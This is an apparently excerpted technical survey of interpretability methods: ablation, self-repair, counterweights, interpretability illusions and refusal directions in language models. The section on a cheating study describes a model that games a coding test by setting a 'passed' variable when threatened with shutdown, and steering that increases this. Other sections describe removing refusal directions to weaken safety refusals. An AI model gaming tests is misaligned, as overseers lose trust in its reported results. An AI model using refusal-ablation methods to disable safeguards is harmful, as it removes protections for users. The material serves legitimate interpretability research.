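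The gains in accuracy are less reliable than the changes in log probability. Before the removal, the 410M model got only 54.6% of the hierarchical prompts right on a task with two possible answers, so it was barely following the rules. When Wang used a gentler removal, replacing the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, so at least one gain disappeared. The changes in log probability kept their signs in all six cases.

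The roles also depend on the task, so "suppressive" describes what a component does for one behaviour on one kind of prompt. In the 410M model, heads that acted as cancellers on one of the rule tasks supported the correct answer when the model had to give antonyms, but as a group still suppressed it when the model had to name capitals.

### Compensation after a removal

Heads and layers can also gain influence after a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts (resample ablation). In their examples, attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer, and several late MLP blocks that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less.

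The Hydra Effect found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. The researchers had expected the effect to be at least as large, because ablation also disrupts whatever depends on the layer. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain its backups. On average, the compensation restored only part of what the model had lost.

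Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text. Using a million tokens in Pythia-1B, they found that for many heads, removal reduced performance by less than the head's direct effect. The model's repair of the loss was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. They traced part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally erase some of what the head writes. These neurons differed between prompts.

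They attribute another part, possibly 30%, to normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the last activation by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. A removed head usually pointed roughly the same way as the rest of the activation, so removing it shortens the activation to a new scale $S'$ and makes everything else larger after the division. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

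$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and the scale shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared, although no head or neuron has changed its output.

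Rushing and Nanda also point out that self-repair can be negative, which they call breakage. If removing a head that supports the right answer reduces support for that answer by more than the head's direct effect, later components have become less accurate because they depended on the head. The measured effect of a removal can therefore overstate a component's own contribution as well as understate it.

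### Measuring ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a single mechanism explains these observations, essentially that of the neuron in the first example. They attribute apparent self-repair to components that oppose a signal at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has been removed. Deleting the signal gives only one measurement, which can't distinguish these components from ones that become active only when something is missing, since both would change their output. They therefore varied the signal by degrees.

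Four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, were asked whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The experiment used only the pairs for which the model answered correctly both times, between 478 and 598 per model. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, mattered most. Replacing the core's activity with its activity on the partner statement cut the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53 to 57%.

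Let $a$ be a core neuron's activity on one prompt and $a'$ its activity on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ is then equivalent to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

If the activity is 6 on the prompt and 2 on the partner, then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. On the partner, the two activities swap roles, so $\Delta = +4$.

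| Neuron set to | Dose on the prompt | Dose on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 (unchanged) | −1 (fully inverted) |
| 4 | 0 (no signal) | 0 (no signal) |
| 2 | −1 (fully inverted) | +1 (unchanged) |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Setting the neuron to zero goes past full inversion on the prompt. On the partner it doubles the original signal instead of removing it.

Next, they measured how other neurons and directions inside later components responded. To find the contribution $E$ of one of these units, they replaced its activity with its value on the partner prompt and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. If the margin rose, the unit had been opposing the verdict and its contribution was negative. They repeated this at each dose of the core, and found that between −1 and +1 the contributions lay close to a straight line:

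$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core, and "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is called a counterweight because it opposes the core, and one with a positive $\gamma$ is called a relay because it passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma illustrates the linear law and where it fails. Its contributions for the two statements in a pair sum to −2.14 at the normal dose of +1 and to +1.09 at −1. The line through these points has $\gamma = -1.61$ and an own contribution of −0.52. It predicts 4.3 at a dose of −3 and 10.8 at −7, but the measured values were 3.3 and 3.9. The response levels off, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

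### How well the dose law holds up

They chose the later units from the model's weights alone, by looking for units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The core could influence 81 of them. For 68 of these, $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These counts are weak evidence about the ratio in the whole model, because a search for other kinds of unit might produce a different one.

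To test the law, they fitted each line at doses of −1, 0 and +1 and then measured the responses at −½ and +½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range, and the predictions accounted for 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual but weaker evidence that it is a straight line, because most smooth curves would also fit at doses between the original ones. The fit also requires separate values of the unit's own contribution for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing the average.

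Averaging also complicates the argument, because each point is a mean over hundreds of prompts. If a unit switched on suddenly but at a different dose on each prompt, its mean response could still look almost straight. Plotting each prompt's responses separately would show whether the unit responds at a fixed rate or switches on suddenly.

Other evidence supports a fixed rate. Units whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tend to have a larger $\gamma$, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment comes from the weights alone, without any ablation. But it predicts a unit's ordinary contribution about as well as it predicts $\gamma$, so it doesn't isolate the response to the core.

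Normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head usually shortens the activation, while swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't have to.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 Small with the John and Mary task. Here the core was a pair of heads that copy the right name. Of the ten known heads in later layers, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The copy-suppression head was by far the strongest, with $\gamma = -0.886$. The next strongest, at −0.127, was one of the heads that earlier work had labelled as backups. One head received most of the core's signal through the copy-suppression head. Its response was curved, but became straight when they also held the copy-suppression head fixed. The result partly depends on including the unedited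 run in the fit. Without it, two of the seven heads failed the test, and a head in an earlier layer, which the edit can't reach, passed it.

A counterweight unit can look inactive in the unedited model. If its own contribution is +0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, it contributes nothing there, just like an irrelevant unit with zero for both numbers, but it contributes +0.5 once the core's signal is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves more generally that measuring single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish dormant backups from components that have nothing to do with the task. Its method removes a main set of components and then looks for others whose removal has become more damaging than before.

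We don't yet know whether every backup has a fixed response of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out, in other settings, a component that is completely unaffected by the core until something is missing and only then becomes active. Apart from the test on GPT-2 Small, their evidence comes from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token. They have not tested for fixed responses in longer replies or with difference-of-means directions.

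The dose formula, however, applies to any ablation that sets a signal to a chosen value. Replacing activity with its average gives doses that average about zero over a balanced set of prompts, but individual doses can be large. If the activity is 4.5 on a prompt and 3.5 on its partner, then $\Delta$ is only −1, and replacing the activity with an average of 3 gives a dose of −2. The largest dose observed with this method was 5.1. Resample ablation is more erratic, since a donor prompt with the same verdict leaves the signal nearly unchanged and one with the opposite verdict inverts it. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found may therefore come from the ablation method rather than the model.

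### When promotion and opposition disappear together

Unlike removing a component, ablating a direction deletes what every component writes along it. In the first example, it deletes 9 units of promotion and 4 of opposition, so the total falls by 5. If the neuron wrote −9 instead of −4, the total would already be zero, and ablating the direction would change nothing, even though three components write along it on every prompt. Wang's smallest model on the hierarchical task comes close to this case, but with heads rather than a direction.

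When large contributions along a direction cancel out and the behaviour doesn't depend on their total, ablating the direction leaves the behaviour unchanged. This null result doesn't show that the model makes no use of the direction. Splitting the total into individual contributions before the ablation would reveal the large terms that cancel out.

Effects can balance on average without balancing on every prompt. When Wang removed both groups of heads from the 410M model on the modular task, the log probability of the correct label fell slightly on average, yet accuracy rose by 8.4 points. A researcher with a null result should count how many answers changed in each direction. For example, ablating the capitulation direction in Llama-8B changed the flip rate by only 1.4 points. Cancellation is one possible reason, but nobody has checked that model for suppressors.

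Ablation at a single layer can have the opposite problem. Suppose a researcher deletes the direction after the two heads have written to it but before the neuron writes. If the neuron takes its input from another part of the activation, it still writes −4, and the total falls from 5 to −4. The loss of 9 overstates what the direction was contributing overall. Ablating at every layer avoids this because it also deletes what the neuron writes.

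Removing the capitulation direction throughout the model still doesn't prevent compensation along other directions. A counterweight might read the capitulation direction and respond by raising the logit of the original answer along a different direction. The removal would then stop this response too. Flips would become rarer because the promoters' signal was gone, but not as rare as if the counterweight had kept responding, so even a complete removal would understate the direction's role.

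The value that replaces the deleted component affects how much counterweights respond. In the earlier four-point example, the groups average 7.8 and 2.8 along the direction. An average example with the behaviour normally has a dose of +1. Zeroing the component changes the dose to −2.12, replacing it with the other group's average changes it to −1, and replacing it with the midpoint of 5.3 changes it to 0. Zeroing therefore shifts the dose about three times as far as using the midpoint does. If counterweights follow the law, they should respond more to zeroing, but less than three times as much, because responses level off outside the range from −1 to +1. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that ablating a refusal direction may release counterweights in this way.

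A researcher can measure the compensation by running the ablation twice, first letting all later components respond freely, then holding the components suspected of compensating to their outputs from the unedited model. If the behaviour falls further in the second run, the difference is the amount those components restored in the first. Holding every later component fixed would be too strict, because it would also block the ones that carry the direction's effect to the output.

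### Directions whose removal increases a behaviour

A direction can also affect a behaviour by suppressing it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an example from a study of whether models can detect tampering with their activations. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as bread, to Gemma3-27B's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts, so they repeated the experiment with the refusal direction removed.

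| | Unedited model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes after an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Says yes without an injection | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Says yes and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |

The model reported injections about six times as often after the removal, and false alarms rose much less. In five models, the researchers compared removing the refusal direction with removing a random direction matched in magnitude, using a quicker measure, the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". Removing the refusal direction improved the separation between trials with and without an injection in all five models, by as much as 58 points in Gemma. Removing the random direction left the separation at or below its original level in most settings, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

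It is less clear that the model became better at detecting injections. In standard signal detection theory, an observer has a noisy internal signal and says yes when it crosses a threshold. The rates after the removal imply that the average signals with and without an injection are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. If the separation was the same before the removal, a model that said yes to 10.8% of injections would give a false alarm about once in 850 trials without an injection, which is hard to tell from the measured rate of 0.0%. A lower threshold can therefore explain nearly all of the change. This agrees with the researchers' idea that refusal training suppresses the report, but the refusal direction may have little to do with detection itself.

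They also found suppressors that appear separate from refusal. Certain features in the later MLP blocks, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injection activates earlier features that suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their values from trials without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. They call this reset an ablation, but it restores the gates' effect instead of removing it. Here too, the effect of an ablation depends on the value it puts in place. The gates behaved similarly after the refusal direction was removed, so removing it did not work by disabling them.

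A removal can also improve a behaviour because the original activation was harmful at that stage of training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models on the task with two names at different stages of training. Early on, the models wrongly preferred the name that appears twice, and the smallest of the three main models chose correctly only 32% of the time. At that point, the heads that copy the repeated name were already active, while the head that later suppresses it had hardly developed. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with neutral averages raised the score for the right name relative to the wrong one by 0.80 in that model.

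Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the whole activation at the second mention of the repeated name. Replacing it with the activation from a prompt with a different name there improved the relative score by 0.953, and replacing it with a random vector of equal length improved it by 0.920. The improvement therefore came from removing the original activation, and the content of the replacement hardly mattered. At the end of training, the same two replacements lowered the score by 4.12 and 4.13. The effect of a direction or an activation in one version of a model can therefore have the opposite sign in a later version.

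### What random directions can reveal about compensation

Researchers can ablate a random direction as a control to test whether later components respond to any disturbance or only to the loss of a particular signal. They have to record each later component's contribution under both ablations, because the final behaviour reflects both the initial loss and the later components' response to it. If a neuron's opposition to the behaviour falls by 2.67 after ablation of the fitted direction but doesn't change after a random ablation of matched size, the neuron probably responds to the fitted direction or to something closely related.

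A random direction that isn't matched for the size of the removed component is too weak for this test. Ablating it takes almost no signal away from the model components that counteract the behaviour, and barely changes the activation's length, which normalisation depends on. In an activation of length 100, removing a component of 20 shortens it to 98.0, and normalisation then enlarges everything else by about 2%. Removing a typical random component of 1.6 enlarges the rest by about 0.01%. Any compensation through normalisation will therefore appear after ablating the fitted direction but not the random one, so it can look specific to the behaviour.

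Comparison with random directions, matched or not, doesn't show how much of an ablation's effect the model has compensated for. Suppose that ablating the fitted direction and ablating a random one both leave the behaviour unchanged. The model may not use the fitted direction, or it may use it and compensate fully for its removal. The difference between the two ablations' effects is zero in both cases. Drawing more random directions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't separate the two explanations.

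Removing the suspected backups as well can show how much they compensate for a removed component. Suppose a promoter writes 4, and a backup writes 0 normally but 3 when the promoter is missing. Removing the backup alone leaves the total unchanged, removing the promoter alone lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 4. The effect of removing the backup therefore grows from 0 to 3 once the promoter is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks components by this growth. In GPT-2 Small, the method recovered the backup heads documented in earlier research, and the paper also reports tests on eight other models.

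Random controls are useful here too, because removing two things nearly always does more damage than removing one. One control removes the promoter along with as many random components as there are backups. The other removes the backups after ablating a random direction instead of the fitted one. If removing the backups after the fitted ablation adds much more damage than the extra removal in either control, the model was compensating for the loss of that direction.

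## When adding and removing disagree, and when one direction is too few

Adding a direction can produce a behaviour that doesn't depend on that direction. One reason is redundancy. If another signal also produces the behaviour, removing the direction won't stop it, just as an OR gate stays on while its other input is on.

Adding the direction may also push the amount along it beyond anything the model normally produces. In the four-point example, the amounts run from 2.6 to 9.2. Suppose a later neuron promotes the behaviour only when the amount exceeds 10, and outputs the excess. It outputs zero on all four examples, so ablation can't change its output. Adding 5 units raises the largest amount from 9.2 to 14.2, so the neuron outputs 4.2.

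Even a small addition can activate a pathway that is normally idle. If the activation along some direction is always zero on ordinary text, ablating that direction changes nothing. A later component may still read that direction, and any addition then gives it an input it never receives on ordinary text.

### Copying a whole activation in Mamba

Jiang found what looks like such a disagreement in Mamba-130M on the parity task. As in the bracket task, Jiang copied the whole activation at the answer position in layer 22 from one string's run into another's. This restored 97.5% of the difference in the logit for the first string's answer, averaged over four training runs with 200 pairs each, and the model then gave that answer 96.6% of the time. But ablating the probe's direction did not, at any layer, lower accuracy by more than three times as much as ablating a random direction.

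The results are compatible because the copy replaces all 768 numbers in the activation, while the ablation deletes only one direction. Deleting a large subspace in these late layers did remove most of the model's performance.

The 97.5% is also less surprising because only one block remains after layer 22. The activation at the answer position therefore almost determines the output, however the information is encoded. The experiment shows that the last block needs little information from other positions, but it does not show which part of the activation holds the parity.

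### Steering and suppression in a study of cheating

*Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026), a post by an independent researcher, reports that steering and suppression gave conflicting results. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, but the experiments are still informative. They used Gemma-2-2B, which nobody had trained to cheat. In the prompts, the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat, for example by setting a variable that marks the test as passed, and another model judges whether it did.

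In this version of the task, adding a "calm and confident" direction raised the cheating rate from 26% to 44%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 4%. In a version where the model could copy a stored answer, both interventions reduced cheating. Adding the direction lowered the rate from 46% to 8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%.

The researcher also computed a difference-of-means direction from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation. In seven tests, cheating was 14 to 52 percentage points more common when the researcher added this direction than when they subtracted it. Three other tests showed no clear change. The interventions were fairly large, since the researcher added 40 units of the direction to activations with a length of about 400, whose typical component along a random direction would be about 8.

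The researcher tried to suppress cheating by training probes on activations from the model's replies and removing the probes' directions at every token. The table gives the results for the probe that predicted cheating, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges.

| Condition | Cheating before and after, judged by Sonnet | Cheating before and after, judged by Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Variable, no steering | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
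| Variable, steered towards calm and confident | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Stored answer, steered towards calm and confident | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was zero according to Sonnet and a fall of 9 points according to Opus. The post concludes that adding directions works and suppressing them doesn't, but the two interventions used different directions. The steering directions were differences of means from stories, added at layer 17, and the suppressed ones came from probes at layer 20. Intervening on a probe's direction often has little effect on behaviour, even when the probe predicts that behaviour well. Subtracting the authorisation direction did reduce cheating, by 5 to 45 points compared with no steering, so the model does respond to changes along that direction.

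The suppression test was also imprecise. The post puts the uncertainty of each comparison at 20 to 25 points, and averaging three of them only reduces this to about 13. Five of the seven reductions from subtracting the authorisation direction were 16 points or less, so suppression could have had an effect of similar size that the test didn't clearly detect. The judges' disagreement adds to the uncertainty, since they put the cheating rate in the same unsteered replies at 80% and 33%. A fair comparison would add and ablate the same direction at the same layer.

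### The interpretability illusion

An edit can activate an idle pathway even when it uses only amounts taken from real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They studied an edit that replaces an activation's amount along one direction with the amount from another run. If $\mathbf{x}_A$ comes from the other run and $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the direction, the edited activation is

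$$\mathbf{x}_B' = \mathbf{x}_B + (\mathbf{x}_A\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}} - \mathbf{x}_B\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}.$$

Their example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It computes three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, from an input $x$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. Makelov and colleagues call the first number causally disconnected because it has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

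Suppose we run the model on the input 1 and replace the activation's component along some direction with the component from a run on the input 5.

| Direction replaced | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the amounts along the direction are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. The edit multiplies their difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, by the direction and adds the result, $(2,2,0)$, to $(1,0,1)$. The difference between the two inputs comes from the first number, and the second number passes it to the output. The network now returns 5, as if the edit had changed the third number, which the network relies on, but that number is still 1.

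Directional ablation does not expose the illusion. Deleting $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from $(1,0,1)$ leaves $(0.5,-0.5,1)$, and the output is zero, just as it is after deleting the third number. So removing a direction can have a large effect even when the network doesn't ordinarily use it to produce its output.

Taking a difference of means partly protects against including a dormant direction. Activations hardly vary along a dormant direction, so both groups have nearly the same average along it, and subtracting the averages nearly cancels it. In this network, the difference of means always points along $(1,0,1)$, which includes the third number and leaves out the dormant one. The protection applies only at the layer where the researcher computed the averages. Optimising a direction for its effect on the output gives no such protection.

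Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on the task where the model must name John or Mary. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, so that replacing the component along either direction would make the model behave as if the names were swapped. They then repeated each edit after removing the direction's disconnected part. In the residual stream, that part was what three important later heads could not read. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction would leave no preference on average.

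| What they replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Such layers have many disconnected directions. This one turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. The residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier components wrote at that token passes through it, so Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions there.

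They acknowledge that the MLP layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They consider this less likely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. I find this persuasive, since random weights can't contain a mechanism that the model learned for the task.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions would also reject good directions. Their example is $(0,0,1)$, the direction of the third number in the small network. The part of this direction that can affect the output is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Editing with only that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even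 the direction everyone accepts seems to get most of its effect from a disconnected part.

The output is 1.8 only if the remaining part keeps its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define their edit by the line this part lies on, which amounts to rescaling the part to length one. The output is then 5, and the good direction passes. This contradicts a footnote by Wu and colleagues, which says rescaling would make the direction look even more illusory.

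Their broader objection still holds, though, because the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so the connected part of every direction lies on the same line, and the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues also concede that rotating the hidden numbers would make their misleading direction look like the real one. They argue that this matters less in a language model, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

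Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The edit in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, and they take this as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that the logit difference can fall by 50% when a probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The change in GPT-2 was much larger. The model normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces this to about 6 times. The direction therefore had a real effect, but it was rarely large enough to change the answer.

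Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. To change facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply produce the other answer, without representing anything the model uses for other facts. The experiment with names does not have this problem, because it tested the directions on new names and sentences.

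The two groups agree that directions of this kind will be common in MLP layers, but they disagree about whether finding one is misleading or informative. Whether a direction is load-bearing depends on whether the model uses it on ordinary inputs, which a successful edit alone can't show.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model that uses one direction for a behaviour may also use others. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed difference-of-means directions for eleven categories of refusal. Some categories concerned safety, while others covered requests that were incomplete, impossible for the model, or based on the idea that it has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

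These cosines are hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions subtract the same harmless average, which may account for some of their similarity. If the averages for two categories and the harmless prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two categories' directions would have a cosine of 0.5. Similar directions also don't reliably have similar effects. In the cheating study, one version of the authorisation direction had a cosine of 0.67 with a version that barely worked and 0.60 with one that worked well.

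Joad and colleagues found that adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. For example, the direction for requests that assume the model has a body led to replies about not being human, while safety directions led to replies about harm or illegality.

The similar refusal rates are partly a ceiling effect. At the main strength reported for Gemma, every direction produced refusals on at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts, which leaves little room for differences. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where adding it left both rates near their original 50%. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker additions, and report that with these too, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together.

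The results of removal were less uniform. After removing the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals seem to depend partly on something else. In a pooled test, a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories changed 70 to 87% of refusals, while the safety direction changed only 2 to 14%. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the statement that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals.

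Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, to explain why different directions have similar effects. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, and others in only one or a few. This supports the idea that different kinds of refusal share a common core, with additional features for particular categories. However, the researchers say their interventions test whether the directions are relevant and do not establish that refusal works through them.

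### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that affect refusal at right angles to one another. Instead of taking averages, they optimised directions for their effects when added and removed, while limiting changes to the model's replies to harmless requests. They then searched for cones in which every direction has these effects. A cone with basis directions $\mathbf{b}_1,\dots,\mathbf{b}_N$ contains every combination

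$$\mathbf{r} = \lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + \lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. In two dimensions, with basis directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cone includes $(0.6,0.8)$ but not $(0.6,-0.8)$. The ban on negative multiples matters because adding the reverse of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 directions from each cone and reported cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. The decline began at fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models, perhaps because their activations contain fewer numbers.

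A cone can exist even if the model uses only one direction. Suppose the model refuses whenever the amount along $\hat{\mathbf{u}} = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ exceeds 5. The activation $(5,5)$ has an amount of 7.1, so the model refuses. Deleting $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,5)$, and deleting $(0,1)$ leaves $(5,0)$. Both have an amount of 3.5, so either deletion stops the refusal, although the two deleted directions are at right angles and the model uses neither on its own.

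This explanation becomes less plausible in higher dimensions. If five directions at right angles all overlap equally with the one the model reads, deleting any one of them removes only a fifth of the amount along it. That could be enough to stop a refusal near the threshold, but not a firm one.

Another reason for caution is that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

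### Right angles and independence

Deleting one direction from an activation doesn't change the amount along a perpendicular direction at that layer, but it can change the amount at later layers. Suppose the activation is $(3,2)$ and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving $(3,3.5)$. If a researcher sets the first number to zero beforehand, the next layer receives $(0,2)$ and adds nothing, so the second number stays at 2 instead of rising to 3.5.

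Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-of-means direction, then measured how strongly each appeared in the last token's activations on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

Steering along one direction can also move activations along another through the text the model writes. In the cheating study, the authorisation direction was at right angles to the calm direction and nearly so to the confident one. Switching from subtracting the authorisation direction to adding it moved the replies' average activation 7.2 units along that direction, but also 3.4 units towards calm and 2.8 towards confident. The post suggests that steering changed the wording of the replies, and the new wording changed the activations.

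Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer $l$ in the set,

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\boldsymbol{\lambda}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without }\boldsymbol{\mu}},\boldsymbol{\lambda}), \qquad \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)},\boldsymbol{\mu}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}^{(l)}_{\text{without }\boldsymbol{\lambda}},\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

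The activations on the right come from runs in which the other direction has been ablated at every layer. The researchers penalised differences between the two sides and found several directions in each model that approximately met the condition. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, though the effect shrank as they searched for more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one, whereas combining difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no improvement.

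The condition is slightly odd because it uses cosines, which also depend on the activation's length. Setting the first number in $(3,4)$ to zero leaves the second unchanged, but raises the activation's cosine with $(0,1)$ from 0.8 to 1. In a large model, one direction usually accounts for little of the length, so this distortion is usually small.

A more serious limitation is that the condition covers only how strongly each direction appears, not how later components use it. Two directions can meet the condition and still feed the same neuron, which adds their amounts and promotes refusal when the total is high enough. Ablating both would then have more effect than ablating either alone, even though they serve a single mechanism. The combined effect in Gemma is therefore good evidence that the directions make different contributions to refusal, but weaker evidence that they belong to separate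 mechanisms.

### Several directions and the one-direction result

Another direction whose removal also disables refusal is consistent with the original one-direction result, because refusal might require both directions. For example, a model might use one direction to represent that a request is harmful and another to start a refusal, so removing either would prevent the refusal.

Evidence of several directions contradicts the stronger claim that only one direction matters, or that the same one accounts for every kind of refusal. The refusals that remained after Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction count against that claim more directly than the cones do. The partial effect on capitulation is similar evidence, since about three quarters of Qwen-7B's flips remained after the ablation. Other directions may cause those flips, but an imprecise estimate of the ablated direction could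 also explain them.

One way to test whether a second direction only overlaps with the original or makes its own contribution is to remove the original first, then see whether removing the second still changes the behaviour. In the example with $(5,5)$, deleting $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ leaves $(0,0)$, so deleting $(1,0)$ afterwards has no further effect. Removing a direction that makes its own contribution could still change the behaviour. The test needs examples on which the behaviour persists after the first removal.
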